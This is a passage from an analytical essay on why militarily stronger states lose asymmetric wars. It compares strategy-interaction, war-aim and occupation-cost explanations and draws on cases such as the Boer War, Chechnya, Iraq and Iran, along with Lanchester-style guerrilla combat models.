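By this count the United States won two contests and lost two, and Arreguín-Toft accepts that it had defeated the communists militarily by 1969. In a French review of the book, Adrien Schu objects that if the strong side won the fighting and still left, the two sides' will to continue must have decided the war. Arreguín-Toft answers that the two lost contests lengthened the war, which gave opposition in the United States time to grow. North Vietnam had separate forces for conventional and guerrilla war, so it could switch between the two faster than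 the Americans could adapt. This argument explains well how strategy prolonged the war, but it attributes the final result to endurance, so it adds to Mack's theory more than it replaces it.

### How much of the trend the theory explains

Arreguín-Toft also uses the theory to explain why weak sides have won more often over time. After the Second World War, he argues, states and rebels copied whatever had recently worked in their part of the world. The United States, its European allies and the Soviet Union built mechanized armies designed to destroy other armies quickly. Rebels in Algeria, Indochina, Cuba, Malaya and the Philippines copied Mao's guerrilla war in China. When such armies fought such rebels, their strategies were mismatched. Opposite-approach wars rose from 5.9 percent of asymmetric wars in 1800–49 to 22.2 percent in 1950–98.

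That increase is too small to explain the trend. Suppose that the weak side always won 63 percent of opposite-approach wars and 24 percent of same-approach wars, which are the averages for the whole two centuries. If *p* is the proportion of opposite-approach wars, the weak side's expected share of victories is

$$0.63\,p + 0.24\,(1-p) = 0.24 + 0.39\,p$$

For 1800–49, *p* is 0.059 and the expected share is 26.3 percent. For 1950–98, *p* is 0.222 and the expected share is 32.7 percent.

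| Period | Opposite-approach wars | Weak side's expected share of wins | Weak side's recorded share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 5.9% | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 10.1% | 27.9% | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 16.1% | 30.3% | 34.9% |
| 1950 onwards | 22.2% | 32.7% | 51.2% |

The change in strategies accounts for a rise of about 6 percentage points, while the recorded rise is about 39. The samples differ slightly, because the proportions of opposite-approach wars come from the article and the recorded victories come from the book, which includes more wars, but this difference is far too small to explain the gap. Counting all five famous guerrilla wars as opposite-approach increases the expected rise to about 14 points, still only roughly a third of the recorded rise.

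Much of the rest of the rise came from wars in which the strategies matched. Schu points out that, on Arreguín-Toft's own figures, weak sides won 7 percent of these wars in 1800–49 and 32 percent in 1950–2003. Such wars make up more than three-quarters of the total in every period, so this change alone would add about 20 points to the weak side's overall share of wins. Weak sides were doing better even in the kind of war that the theory predicts they should lose. The strong side's losses in such wars since 1950 include the Korean War, the Six-Day War and the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, all fought mainly between conventional armies.

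### Whether a strong state can switch

If a mismatched strategy does so much harm, a strong state should notice and change it. Schu asks why only the weak should learn from other people's wars. Arreguín-Toft replies that forces and doctrine are hard to change. An army's equipment, training and organization all fit together, so one built for tank battles cannot quickly become good at fighting guerrillas, and its traditions and internal interests also make change harder. States also prepare for the threat that worries them most. The United States and the Soviet Union each expected their most important war to be against the other in central Europe, so building armies for that war was sensible even if those armies then did badly in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

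This reply is more convincing about the first year of a war than about the fifth. Arreguín-Toft praises the Americans for adapting well in Vietnam, and the 29 wars in which one pairing followed another are evidence that armies change their approach. But some changes are much easier than others. Shelling a village takes no retraining, while the Marines' method needed patient troops and a lot of time, so a frustrated army is more likely to become brutal than skilful. Arreguín-Toft describes how a government that does not want to call up reserves or lose more soldiers may be tempted to turn to barbarism because it spares its own side.

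The theory also has trouble classifying the patient strategy of winning over the population. Schu complains that it is neither a direct attack nor barbarism. In his comment on Richardson's review, Arreguín-Toft answered that it is the other main indirect strategy, which he calls conciliation. Conciliation against guerrillas would then be one indirect strategy against another, so the strong side should win quickly. Yet in his article he advises governments to prepare the public for a long war, because even an ideal campaign of this kind takes time.

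### Whether barbarism defeats guerrillas

The theory's most uncomfortable prediction is that barbarism defeats guerrillas. The 76 percent figure is not a test of this prediction, because it combines wars of barbarism against guerrillas with wars between two conventional armies.

Arreguín-Toft's example is the Murid War of 1830–59, in which the Russian empire conquered the Muslim tribes of the Caucasus Mountains. The Murids raided Russian forts and settlements from mountain fortresses and ambushed Russian columns in the beech forests of Chechnya. The Russians eventually cut down most of the forest, brought up heavy artillery and destroyed the fortresses, and resistance soon collapsed. In this account, the Murids lost because they lost their refuge, and violence against civilians played little part. Arreguín-Toft also lists the war among eight in which conciliation, such as bribes, amnesties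 and political reforms, contributed to the outcome. The war lasted 29 years, although his theory implies that a same-approach war should be short.

Britain's war against the two Boer republics, the Transvaal and the Orange Free State, is a better test because the strategies changed while the opponents stayed the same. Wessels (2011), in *Boer Guerrilla and British Counter-Guerrilla Operations in South Africa, 1899 to 1902*, describes how the Boers began conventionally, besieging towns and holding defensive lines. They won three battles in one week of December 1899. In February 1900 more than 4,000 of them surrendered at Paardeberg, and in March the British took Bloemfontein, the Free State's capital. Boer leaders met at Kroonstad four days later and decided to fight on in small mobile units. They hoped to drain Britain's resources until a political backlash there produced a better settlement,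 a strategy much like the one Mack's theory implies. In late March 1,500 Boers surprised a British force at Sannaspos and captured 426 soldiers, with only three Boers killed.

The British responded by burning the farms that supplied the guerrillas with food and information, and by moving Boer and black civilians into camps. Blockhouses and mobile columns made it harder for the Boers to move. *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, a collection on war and civilians, puts the damage at about 30,000 farmsteads. More than half of the republics' 219,000 Afrikaners lost their livelihoods, as did over 100,000 black civilians. News of their families in the camps made fighters question whether to continue. Arreguín-Toft writes that as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died in the camps, though the British had not intended this. That is equivalent to about one in eight of the republics' Afrikaners.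 The war ended in May 1902 with the Boers' defeat.

*Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* (Downes 2007) uses this war to challenge the common belief that violence against civilians has to be selective to work. Some governments have beaten insurgents with indiscriminate violence, and Downes examines the conditions under which it can succeed. One condition in South Africa was probably the small population. The British could empty the countryside by removing a few hundred thousand people, but no army could have emptied the countryside in Vietnam. The blockhouses and mobile columns also helped the British win, so it is hard to say how much the camps and the burning achieved by themselves.

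The victory may also have hurt Britain politically in the long run. ERC Securing Europe, a historical research project, links the British methods to the National Party's election victory in 1948, which brought in apartheid and led towards South Africa's withdrawal from the Commonwealth. The election came forty-six years after the war and had many other causes, but it is the kind of outcome Arreguín-Toft has in mind when he writes that barbarism can win a war but always backfires if the aim is lasting political control. "Always" is too strong, since Russia ruled the Caucasus for more than a century after the Murid War. By 2011 Arreguín-Toft was less sure even of the military benefit, and wrote that barbarism should work in theory but does not in practice.

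### Evidence from Chechnya

Case studies cannot show what would have happened without the violence. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, estimated this for Chechnya, where Russian artillery shelled villages more or less at random between 2000 and 2005. One base had a doctrine of firing at irregular intervals to make it dangerous for insurgents to move. Shelling from another was mostly due to drunkenness and accidents. Lyall matched the village hit in each of 159 strikes with an unshelled village that was similar in population, poverty, terrain and earlier violence. He then counted insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike.

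Attacks in the shelled villages fell from an average of 2.11 to 1.50, and in the comparison villages from 2.15 to 2.05. The shelled villages therefore had an average of 0.51 fewer attacks than the trend in the comparison villages would predict, a reduction of 24 percent. Lyall found no sign that the attacks had moved to neighbouring villages. The shelling killed at least 265 civilians, and he estimates that it prevented about 81 attacks and saved the lives of about 71 soldiers and militiamen on the Russian side.

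Most earlier research had concluded that indiscriminate violence creates more insurgents than it removes. Lyall suggests that villagers may instead blame the insurgents for drawing fire and press them to stop. But he warns against using 90 days of results to judge how wars end. He also could not compare shelling with a serious attempt to win villagers over, because the Russian army did not make one. Siroky's *Random or Retributive?* makes a related criticism, using ethnographic evidence from Chechen villages in the same period. A short-term drop in attacks where the violence occurred does not prove that it works, because someone who has lost relatives might wait years to take revenge, or take it elsewhere.

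Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, argues that low and moderate levels of government violence increase rebellion, but that violence above some threshold suppresses it. Past that point, rebels lose people faster than they can recruit them, and civilians decide that it is safer to side with the government, even if it is killing more innocent people than the rebels are. He tested this on monthly records from Chechnya's districts between 2000 and 2012. His main model predicts fewer than one rebel attack in a district after a month with no government operations, 18 after a month with 100, and fewer than one after a month with 250. He also examined 71 countries using four datasets and found the same rise and fall in 60 to 94 percent of them, depending on the dataset.

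The evidence for the falling part of this curve is thin. The average district had 17 government operations a month, and very few came near 250. A second version of the model predicts almost 300 rebel attacks a month just below the threshold, but no district ever recorded more than 64. Lyall's result also fits poorly with Zhukov's, because attacks fell after single artillery strikes, which are far from extreme repression. The only finding the two studies share is that violence against civilians sometimes suppresses attacks.

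Zhukov does not present extreme repression as a lasting solution. Many governments cannot or will not go that far, and those that do must maintain a police state afterwards. Violence returned to Chechnya in the 1990s despite two centuries of Russian and Soviet efforts to suppress it, including mass deportation.

### Restraint

Guerrillas count on their enemy to show some restraint, because they leave their homes and families within its reach. After the fall of Bloemfontein, the Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to surrender. According to Arreguín-Toft, their faith in British civility tipped them towards fighting on, but that faith turned out to be misplaced.

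The enemy's purpose matters as well as its scruples. A state that wants to tax a country or use its labour has a practical reason to keep most of the people alive, which protects guerrillas even if that state is ruthless. An attacker that wants only the land has no such reason. Arreguín-Toft accepts that guerrilla warfare can then do more harm than it is worth, since there may be nobody left to win for. In 1967 McNamara concluded that forcing North Vietnam to its breaking point would have meant something close to genocide. North Vietnam's strategy worked partly because the United States was not willing to do that.

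## The view that the strong side's war aim decides

Mack and Arreguín-Toft explain why strong states give up, but they say less about why governments keep starting wars they later abandon. Patricia Sullivan thinks it depends on what the strong state wants. Governments are much better at predicting what it will take to seize something than what it will take to make someone obey, so they are more likely to start the second kind of war by miscalculation.

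The distinction between taking what you want and making someone give it to you comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966). An army can take a hill by driving the defenders off it, whatever they think. But if it wants a government to stop arming rebels abroad, it can destroy a great deal and still fail, because that government has to decide to stop. Schelling called this second use of force compellence. *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran* contrasts it with deterrence, which only tries to keep an opponent from acting. According to a Small Wars Journal article, Schelling held that coercion works only if the opponent understands the demand, believes that more pain could follow, and sees how giving in would end it.

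A state's war aim is brute-force if the state can seize and hold what it wants whether or not the opponent complies, and coercive if the state can succeed only when the opponent changes its behaviour.

### Sullivan's scale

Sullivan treats the two as ends of a scale. Taking territory is at the brute-force end. In 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait without needing Saddam Hussein to agree to anything.

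Removing a regime comes next, since an army can capture the capital and drive out the rulers. Propping up a government by force is harder. Troops can guard the ministries, but the government is safe only if the rebels stop fighting and the population stops helping them. Changing another government's policy is at the coercive end, because only that government can make the change. The American bombing of North Vietnam sought such a change and failed. Coercive aims can succeed, though, as when Serbia withdrew its forces from Kosovo after eleven weeks of NATO bombing in 1999.

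### Why the costs overrun

A government goes to war if it expects its aim to be worth the lives and money the war will take. It can estimate each side's capacity for destruction reasonably well by counting troops, aircraft and tanks, but it has no similar way to measure the opponent's resolve. This uncertainty matters less for a brute-force aim, because a determined army that has lost its tanks still loses the territory, than for a coercive aim, where the losses needed to succeed depend largely on the opponent's resolve.

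If *V* is what the aim is worth to the strong state, *C* the true cost and *Ĉ* the government's estimate, the wars that it starts and then abandons are those in which

$$\hat{C} < V < C$$

An example with invented numbers shows why larger errors produce more of these wars. Suppose *V* is 10, half of all possible wars would cost 6, and the other half would cost 14. The government underestimates the cost as often as it overestimates it, by 2 for brute-force aims and by 5 for coercive ones.

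| Aim | True cost | If the estimate is too low | If the estimate is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force | 6 | Expects 4, fights and wins | Expects 8, fights and wins |
| Brute-force | 14 | Expects 12, stays out | Expects 16, stays out |
| Coercive | 6 | Expects 1, fights and wins | Expects 11, stays out |
| Coercive | 14 | Expects 9, fights and gives up at 10 | Expects 19, stays out |

The government wins every brute-force war it starts but only half of the coercive ones, although its estimates are right on average. It fails because it chooses wars by the losses it expects, and so tends to choose those whose losses it has underestimated. If some weak opponents give in to a threat before any fighting starts, its record gets worse, because most of the remaining wars are against opponents who will hold out.

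*At What Price Victory?* (Sullivan 2008) adds that uncertainty makes these wars longer. A government learns how determined its opponent is mainly by fighting it, so it may lose many lives and much money before it realizes that its aim is not worth the losses needed to achieve it.

The point at which a government gives up is less fixed than *V* implies. In a 2010 study of democracies, Sullivan and Michael Koch found that when a leader's approval fell, left-leaning governments became more likely to withdraw troops, while right-leaning ones tended to fight on. An election could therefore change how much a government will bear before it ends the same war.

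### The 2007 study and its successors

*War Aims and War Outcomes* (Sullivan, 2007) tested the theory on 122 wars and interventions between 1945 and 2001. In each, the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker state or armed group. Sullivan counted the major power as successful if it achieved its main political objective. The major powers failed 39 percent of the time.

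Her statistical model puts the chance of success at over 75 percent for pure brute-force aims and 20 percent for fully coercive ones. It also accounts for the kind of opponent and whether either side had an ally. The university where she then worked described the results in a press release, *Study finds that weaker nations prevail in 39 percent of military conflicts*. The model classified 80 percent of the 122 conflicts correctly. Always predicting a win for the major power would have been right 61 percent of the time, or in about 23 fewer conflicts.

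The model gave the United States a 93 percent chance in the Gulf War of 1991 and the Soviet Union a 7 percent chance in Afghanistan. The war aim alone doesn't explain the Soviet figure, which is well below 20 percent even though propping up a government is not the most coercive aim on the scale. Other factors in the model must have lowered it, most likely the guerrilla opponents and the foreign support they received.

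Once Sullivan controlled for the aim, neither the strategies of the two sides nor the strong side's regime type helped predict the outcome. Sending more troops did not help either, nor did a larger advantage in material power. Her result on regime type agrees with Lyall's, although Zhukov found some evidence that democracies do better against insurgents.

Sullivan replies to Arreguín-Toft that a strong state can absorb the losses from a bad strategy and change to a better one. Arreguín-Toft thinks armies are too rigid to do this quickly. Against explanations based on resolve, Sullivan cites the Gulf War, which many analysts expected to be difficult because they thought the Iraqi army was highly determined. The example shows that an opponent's resolve matters less when the aim is territory, but also that experts can badly misjudge how difficult a brute-force war will be. In this case they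 erred on the safe side by overestimating the difficulty.

Two more studies reported similar gaps. The 2008 paper added figures for how long interventions lasted. The study with Koch, *Military Intervention by Powerful States, 1945–2003* (2009), introduced a dataset of the aims, costs and results of the five powers' interventions. *Under the Influence*, an article in World Politics Review, reported its main results.

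| Study | Brute-force aims | Aims that need compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 2007, 122 interventions | Over 75% predicted success | 20% predicted success if fully coercive |
| 2008 | 75% success, average of 15 months | Under 50% success, average of 36 months |
| 2009, 126 interventions | Success almost every time | Under a third succeeded |

The figures for coercive aims differ partly because the 20 percent is a prediction for the far end of the scale, while the others are success rates for groups of interventions. The studies cover largely the same interventions by the same five states, so they do not independently confirm one another. They show that the gap does not depend on one way of dividing up the aims, but they cannot establish whether Sullivan judged those aims correctly.

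### Iraq and the problem of shifting aims

The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the hardest case for a theory in which each war is judged by its main aim. *Why The U.S. Does Not Win Wars Anymore*, from the University of Texas at Austin, points out that American forces took 21 days to capture Baghdad and 3,174 days to leave. If the aim was to remove Saddam Hussein, the war was a quick success and the insurgency that followed does not count against it, but few people would describe the whole war that way.

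Sullivan replies that the United States changed its aim. In her model, the United States had an almost 70 percent chance of removing the regime. Once the aim became keeping a new government in power without the population's support, the chance of success fell to just under 26 percent, with an expected duration of ten years. She did not claim that anyone could have foreseen the details of what followed.

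The reply is fair, but a government deciding whether to invade needs the chance that both stages will work. Using her figures, that is

$$0.70 \times 0.26 \approx 0.18$$

or roughly the chance she gives a fully coercive aim. The high success rate for removing regimes is therefore misleading for any government that also cares who rules afterwards, as most do. The University of Texas article describes the goal of many recent American wars as replacing a regime with a stable liberal democracy. If that was the goal in Iraq from the beginning, the aim did not shift, and "regime removal" was the wrong label for it.

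The Iraq war also tested the model outside its data, which ended in 2001. The ten-year estimate was close: American troops left in December 2011, after about 8.7 years. It is harder to say whether the United States succeeded. The US-backed government was still in office when the troops left, but in 2014 it lost Mosul, one of the country's largest cities, to the Islamic State, and American forces returned. A researcher could reasonably have recorded the war as a success in 2012 and as a failure in 2014.

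The military historian Peter Mansoor explains the same pattern differently. *Why America Can't Win Its Wars* accepts that regime change came easily in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya, but blames the bloody aftermaths on a limited commitment to stabilizing those countries. Defense Priorities' *Grand strategy* (2025) suggests that the commitment was limited because no rival great power forced the United States to devote the resources that nation-building needed. This is compatible with Sullivan's theory, in which a state gives up once its losses exceed what the aim is worth to it. The disagreement is over whether a larger commitment would have worked. Sullivan's finding on troop numbers suggests that it would not have, but governments tend to send more troops to the wars that are going badly, which could hide a real benefit of sending them.

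Aims can also shift several times within one war. In June 1950 the United States went into Korea to save the South. That autumn it tried to unify the country, and after China intervened it went back to defending the South. The United States succeeded by the first and last of these aims but failed by the second.

### Whether a researcher can identify the aim

A researcher who classifies war aims usually knows how the war ended, and this can influence the classification. *Under the Influence* lists the defence of an ally among the aims for which force nearly always works, but it gives Vietnam, where the United States was defending an ally, as an example of a war for political influence. The American aim could be described as protecting South Vietnam's territory, propping up its government or making North Vietnam change its policy. These descriptions cover nearly the whole of Sullivan's scale,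 and someone who knows that the United States lost will find the coercive ones more natural.

Her categories limit this danger somewhat. It is easier to tell from official statements whether a state wanted territory or a change of policy than to judge directly how much its aim depended on the opponent's compliance. In a stricter test, researchers would classify each aim using only documents written before the fighting started.

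A deeper difficulty is that an aim's category can depend on how the strong state fights. The Scholars Strategy Network, a site where academics present their research, has a summary of Sullivan's later book that limits the near-certain success to states that use ground forces in direct attempts to take territory or overthrow a regime. A state that tries to bring down a regime by bombing it has the same aim but depends on the regime's own people to overthrow it. If strategy helps to determine whether an aim needs compliance, controlling for the aim also removes part of the effect of strategy. Sullivan's null result on strategy is therefore weaker evidence against Arreguín-Toft than it seems.

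The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran at the end of February 2026 illustrates this. President Trump first said it would last a month. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* describes how the American aims changed. The official aims were to destroy Iran's missiles, naval forces and nuclear programme, and to end its support for armed groups abroad. Statements by American and Israeli leaders, and the opening attacks on Iran's leadership, suggested that they also hoped for regime change. Later the emphasis moved towards the coercive end of the scale, to reopening the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route, and changing Iran's behaviour in general.

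By July, according to Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026), the regime had neither collapsed nor given in. In November, Schmitt's *The Iran War* (2026) judged that the United States had won nearly every engagement but was losing the war. Sullivan's theory fits this outcome well if hoping for a regime to collapse under bombing counts as a coercive aim. If that hope counts as regime removal, her scale would have put the chance of success much too high.

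### Later tests

Sullivan's book *Who Wins?* (2012) covers almost 2,000 violent disputes between countries from 1919 to 2001, not only those involving the five major powers. She used a selection model, which estimates how cases enter the sample and corrects the analysis of outcomes for it. Military strength was highly correlated with success when the aim could be achieved by brute force, but stronger states were less likely to succeed when the aim required the other side to comply.

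Strong states may find coercion harder because they demand more, or because the opponents who would give in to them do so early, leaving the stubborn ones to fight. That seems likelier than extra strength making coercion harder in itself. The selection model should correct for some of these effects, but only to the extent that the data include what made opponents stubborn.

*Military power and political objectives in armed interventions*, which covers over 170 interventions between 1945 and 2001, argues that powerful states often use a little force in policy disputes to find out how determined the opponent is. This is another reason to interpret the failures carefully. A state that bombs briefly and stops once it learns that the opponent will not give in has failed in Sullivan's sense, but it may have lost little and learned what it wanted to know. Not all the failures can be of this kind,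 since interventions with compliance-dependent aims lasted three years on average.

The evidence on the claim about uncertainty is less direct. *Power, Uncertainty, and War Duration* (Irajpanah, 2023) analysed the language of 188 National Intelligence Estimates, the formal assessments of the American intelligence agencies. Analysts seemed at least as uncertain about adversaries of similar strength as about much weaker or stronger ones. This is evidence against the idea that lopsided conflicts are generally harder to predict. Sullivan's claim is about aims, though, so a direct test would compare forecasts made before brute-force wars with forecasts made before coercive ones.

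*Characteristics of Successful Military Interventions* (Kavanagh and Frederick 2019), published by the American research organization RAND, is the broadest later comparison. It covers 145 American interventions from 1898 to 2016. Because aims can shift, it splits the interventions into 492 objectives, each of which could apply at a different time. The United States fully achieved 63 percent of these objectives, partly achieved 29 percent and failed completely at 8 percent. It did best with narrow objectives that served its own interests inside the target country, and worst with broad regional ones.

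This supports Sullivan only indirectly, because a narrow objective is not always a brute-force one. The sample also includes missions to deter attacks on allies, and many of those missions involved no fighting, so the 63 percent is not comparable with her 61 percent.

Kavanagh and Frederick also compared the actual length of ten interventions with the length officials had expected. Nine overran, and the tenth had no expected end. Officials expected the Korean War to last less than six months, and it lasted three years. They expected three years in Vietnam, and the United States stayed for thirteen. This confirms that governments underestimate how long interventions will last, but it does not show that coercive aims cause the largest errors, because the Korean War began as a defence of territory and overran by a larger factor than Vietnam.

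The RAND work partly contradicts Sullivan on troops. The full report, *Characteristics of Successful U.S. Military Interventions* (Kavanagh, Frederick and colleagues, 2019), found that the United States had generally achieved its objectives in combat and counterinsurgency since 1945 when it sent substantial ground forces. The benefit was less clear for building institutions, where planning and non-military resources could matter more. A follow-up, *Assessing Trade-Offs in U.S. Military Intervention Decisions*, found that earlier and larger interventions had good outcomes more often, but also had some of the worst. Sullivan's average could hide such differences, because extra troops may help defeat an army but do little to make a government legitimate.

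Sullivan has since worked with Johannes Karreth to build a dataset of 197 internal conflicts between 1945 and 2013, which she describes in *Strategies and Tactics in Armed Conflict* (2019). Seventeen of its measures record how governments and intervening states fought, so researchers can test strategy in more detail than Arreguín-Toft's four pairings allow.

The RAND report also found that American objectives became more ambitious over time and that success became less common. A similar change in aims may help explain why strong states in general have won fewer asymmetric wars since the nineteenth century. Colonial powers mostly wanted land, while the major powers since 1945 have more often wanted a friendly government or a change of policy. Sullivan's data on interventions cannot test this explanation because they begin after the Second World War. The explanation also assumes that holding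 land is still a brute-force aim after the conquest, when the conqueror has to govern its inhabitants.

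## The view that occupying a hostile population costs too much

An army that has conquered a country still has to find the people who are fighting back. Insurgents live among civilians, dress like them and often belong to the same families. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas, in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), calls the difficulty of telling the two apart the identification problem. An occupier may have ample force and still not know whom to use it on, and finding out can take more soldiers, money and years than the country is worth to it.

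Local people know most of what the occupier is missing. A patrol can see a man digging beside a road, but his neighbours know whether he is laying a pipe or a bomb. Kalyvas argues that they will tell the soldiers only if they expect to survive it, and they are unlikely to expect that in a village where guerrillas come in after the soldiers leave at dusk. The occupier therefore needs information to gain control of a village, but must have some control before people will provide it. Kalyvas studied the fighting of 1943–44 in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece. He found that killings of chosen individuals were common in villages where one side was dominant but still had a rival. They were rare where control was evenly split, because denouncing a neighbour there was too dangerous.

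### A firefight with an enemy nobody can see

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, modelled battles with equations during the First World War, and an adaptation of them shows how much hiding helps. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) sets out the basic version, in which soldiers on both sides can see their targets and each soldier destroys enemies at a constant rate. A side's strength is then the effectiveness of each soldier multiplied by the square of the number of soldiers, so an army twice as large as its opponent wins even if each enemy soldier is three times as deadly.

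The American defence analyst Seymour Deitchman changed the rules for one side in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962). As Kisi and Hirose (1966), in *Winning Probability in an Ambush Engagement*, describe his set-up, guerrillas in ambush fire on regulars who are in full view, and the regulars shoot back blindly into the area where they suppose the guerrillas to be. If *R* is the number of regulars and *G* the number of guerrillas,

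$$\frac{dR}{dt} = -gG, \qquad \frac{dG}{dt} = -rRG$$

The guerrillas aim their fire, so the regulars' losses depend only on how many guerrillas are shooting and how effective each one is (*g*). The guerrillas' losses depend on how many regulars are shooting and on how many guerrillas there are to hit by chance. The constant *r* is small when the regulars know little about where the guerrillas are.

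Dividing the second equation by the first removes time, and the result can be integrated:

$$\frac{dG}{dR} = \frac{rR}{g} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{rR^2}{2} - gG = \text{constant}$$

If the constant is positive at the start, it stays positive, and the regulars can never fall to zero. They therefore win if

$$\frac{rR^2}{2} > gG$$

Suppose that *g* is 0.1, *r* is 0.0001 and there are 100 guerrillas. The regulars need more than √200,000 soldiers, or about 447. If better information makes their fire ten times as effective, they need about 141.

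| Guerrillas | Regulars needed, poor information | Ratio | Regulars needed, tenfold better information | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 224 | 8.9 to 1 | 71 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 100 | 447 | 4.5 to 1 | 141 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 400 | 894 | 2.2 to 1 | 283 | 0.7 to 1 |

Tenfold better information helps the regulars about as much as tripling their troops. The ratio of regulars to guerrillas they need is highest against the smallest bands, because a few people are harder to hit by chance than many. Even in the better-informed case, where each regular starts out as deadly as each guerrilla, the regulars need 141 soldiers against 100 guerrillas, because their fire becomes less effective as the guerrillas thin out. In MacKay's account of unaimed fire, guerrillas also benefit from spreading out, since doubling the area they occupy halves the effect of each shot.

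Deitchman concluded that guerrillas could beat regulars with superior numbers and weapons, and that the high ratios of regulars to guerrillas in recent successful campaigns would be extremely hard to reduce. But his equations describe a single ambush in which both sides fight to the finish, and real guerrillas leave long before that. Schaffer (1968), who built similar equations for small guerrilla engagements, judged them inadequate for predicting how an insurgency would end. The equations also treat information as a fixed number, although an army's behavior affects what people are willing to tell it.

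### When both armies live off the population

Atkinson, Gutfraind and Kress (2011), in *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts*, model a whole war instead of a single fight. Both sides draw recruits and intelligence from the people they control. A share *S* of the population supports the government and the rest supports the rebels. Each side attacks from its friendly areas, and fights better when it is freeing its own supporters than when it is subduing the other side's. Let *q* be the rate at which the rebels win back rebel-minded areas, divided by the rate at which the government takes them. The government wins only if

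$$q < \frac{S}{1-S}$$

To win with 40 percent support, the government has to fight one and a half times as effectively as the rebels in hostile areas. With 20 percent support it has to be four times as effective, and with 10 percent, nine times. The government can avoid defeat by fighting well among its own supporters, but it cannot win the war that way.

The condition does not depend on how many troops each side starts with. Starting numbers are decisive in Deitchman's ambush because neither side replaces its dead. In the longer war, both armies keep recruiting from the population, so the initial advantage wears off. A foreign occupier falls between these cases because it brings its troops from home. When Atkinson and colleagues add an outside power that takes no losses, the side it helps can no longer be beaten, but that side wins only if the outside firepower used in hostile areas passes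 a threshold, which is higher when local support is low. Below the threshold, the war settles into a stalemate, and the occupier then faces the contest of endurance that Mack describes.

Atkinson and colleagues had no reliable data to test their model, but they applied it to wars under way in June 2011. They expected a long stalemate in Libya unless foreign help shifted to the regions loyal to Muammar Gaddafi, but Tripoli fell that August. In Afghanistan they expected the stalemate to continue if people's loyalties stayed fixed. In another version of the model, people drift towards whichever side seems to be winning, no stalemate is stable, and one side ends up with everything. The Taliban's takeover in the summer of 2021, when many districts and cities surrendered with little fighting, looks much more like that version.

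### Armies that stopped foraging

If information matters this much, armies that mix with the population should do better than those that don't. Lyall and Wilson use this idea to explain why states' win rate against insurgents halved after the First World War. Nineteenth-century armies foraged, meaning they bought, requisitioned or looted most of their supplies where they fought. This was often brutal, but it forced soldiers to deal with local people constantly, so they learned who held power, who was feuding with whom and who might change sides. These armies could also deploy most of their men as infantry.

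A mechanized army needs fuel and spare parts that no village can provide. It ships them in from home, guards the supply route and lives on large isolated bases. Many of its soldiers operate or repair machines, so fewer are available to walk around and talk to local people. Vehicles let the army cover more ground, but its soldiers pass through places without getting to know them. The change began before tanks existed. In the 22 foraging-era wars in which armies used railways for supply, those armies did somewhat worse than armies that foraged for everything.

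Lyall and Wilson measured mechanization by the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle in a state's whole army in the year before each war. They controlled for regime type, terrain, distance, national power and foreign help to the insurgents. The figures below are proportional changes, so a fall of 50 percent would cut a state's chance of winning from 40 percent to 20 percent, for example.

| Change | Estimated effect on the state's chance of winning | 95 percent interval |
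|---|---|---|
| From the least to the most mechanized quarter of armies, 1918–2005 | −50% | −89% to −7% |
| The same, 1945–2005 | −61% | −116% to −3% |
| From home government to foreign occupier | −59% | −86% to −27% |
| Using more than 25 helicopters, 1945–2005 | −58% | −92% to −22% |

The intervals are very wide, and one includes a fall of more than 100 percent, which is impossible for a probability. The estimates are therefore better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. The helicopter result is also the easiest to explain another way. States that used helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, and the others won 41 of 103, but governments probably send helicopters to wars that are already large and going badly.

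Lyall and Wilson compared wars within the same decade and found that the more mechanized armies still did worse. This is a good answer to the objection that nationalism, mass media and decolonization grew over the same century as mechanization, so any of them could be responsible instead. Their measure of mechanization has another weakness, though, because it counts all the vehicles a state owned, including those it didn't send to the war.

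The occupier result is less secure than it looks in the table. Foreign rule made no detectable difference before 1918, although European empires were as foreign to their subjects then as later. Lyall and Wilson think the kind of nationalism that mobilizes people against foreigners spread with mass literacy, economic development and decolonization. If so, the disadvantage of being an occupier is specific to a period rather than a constant of human behaviour. The effect also shrank by about two-fifths, and was no longer statistically significant, once they allowed for countries with unusually good or bad records. This test is harsh because it sorts countries by the same results it is meant to explain, but the mechanization effect survived it.

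Armies have not corrected the problem, by this account, because industry and prestige both favour machines. The United States and the Soviet Union built up their clients' armies on the model of their own, and new states saw tanks as a sign of modernity. Afghanistan, Angola, Algeria and Yemen, which have little industry and faced enemies at home, became at least as mechanized as the countries that invented this way of fighting.

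### Two divisions in northern Iraq

Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions that occupied neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003–04, because statistics on whole wars cannot show whether relying on vehicles deprives an army of information.

| | 101st Air Assault Division | 4th Infantry Division |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers per vehicle | 68 | 10 |
| Inhabitants of its area | 6.4 million | 3.4 million |
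| Patrols per day | 200–250, mostly on foot | 169, mostly in vehicles (including attached units) |
| Arrests per day | 11 | 33 |
| Insurgent attacks per day | 5 | The most of any division (average for all divisions about 25) |
| Soldiers killed | 84 | 34 |

The 101st Airborne Division had few armoured vehicles, so its soldiers patrolled on foot. They handed out the number of an anonymous tip line, and the division made formal agreements with tribal leaders. Weekly tips from Iraqis rose from none in May 2003 to about 150 in September and 370 in January 2004. The 4th Infantry Division drove through towns in armoured columns to impress people, which one American soldier called "brain surgery with a hammer". According to the army's inspector general, it was detaining whole villages because its soldiers had too little information to work out who mattered. Sharqat, a small city, lay half in each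 division's area. Its mayor repeatedly asked for the 101st to take over the 4th's half, where insurgent activity was growing.

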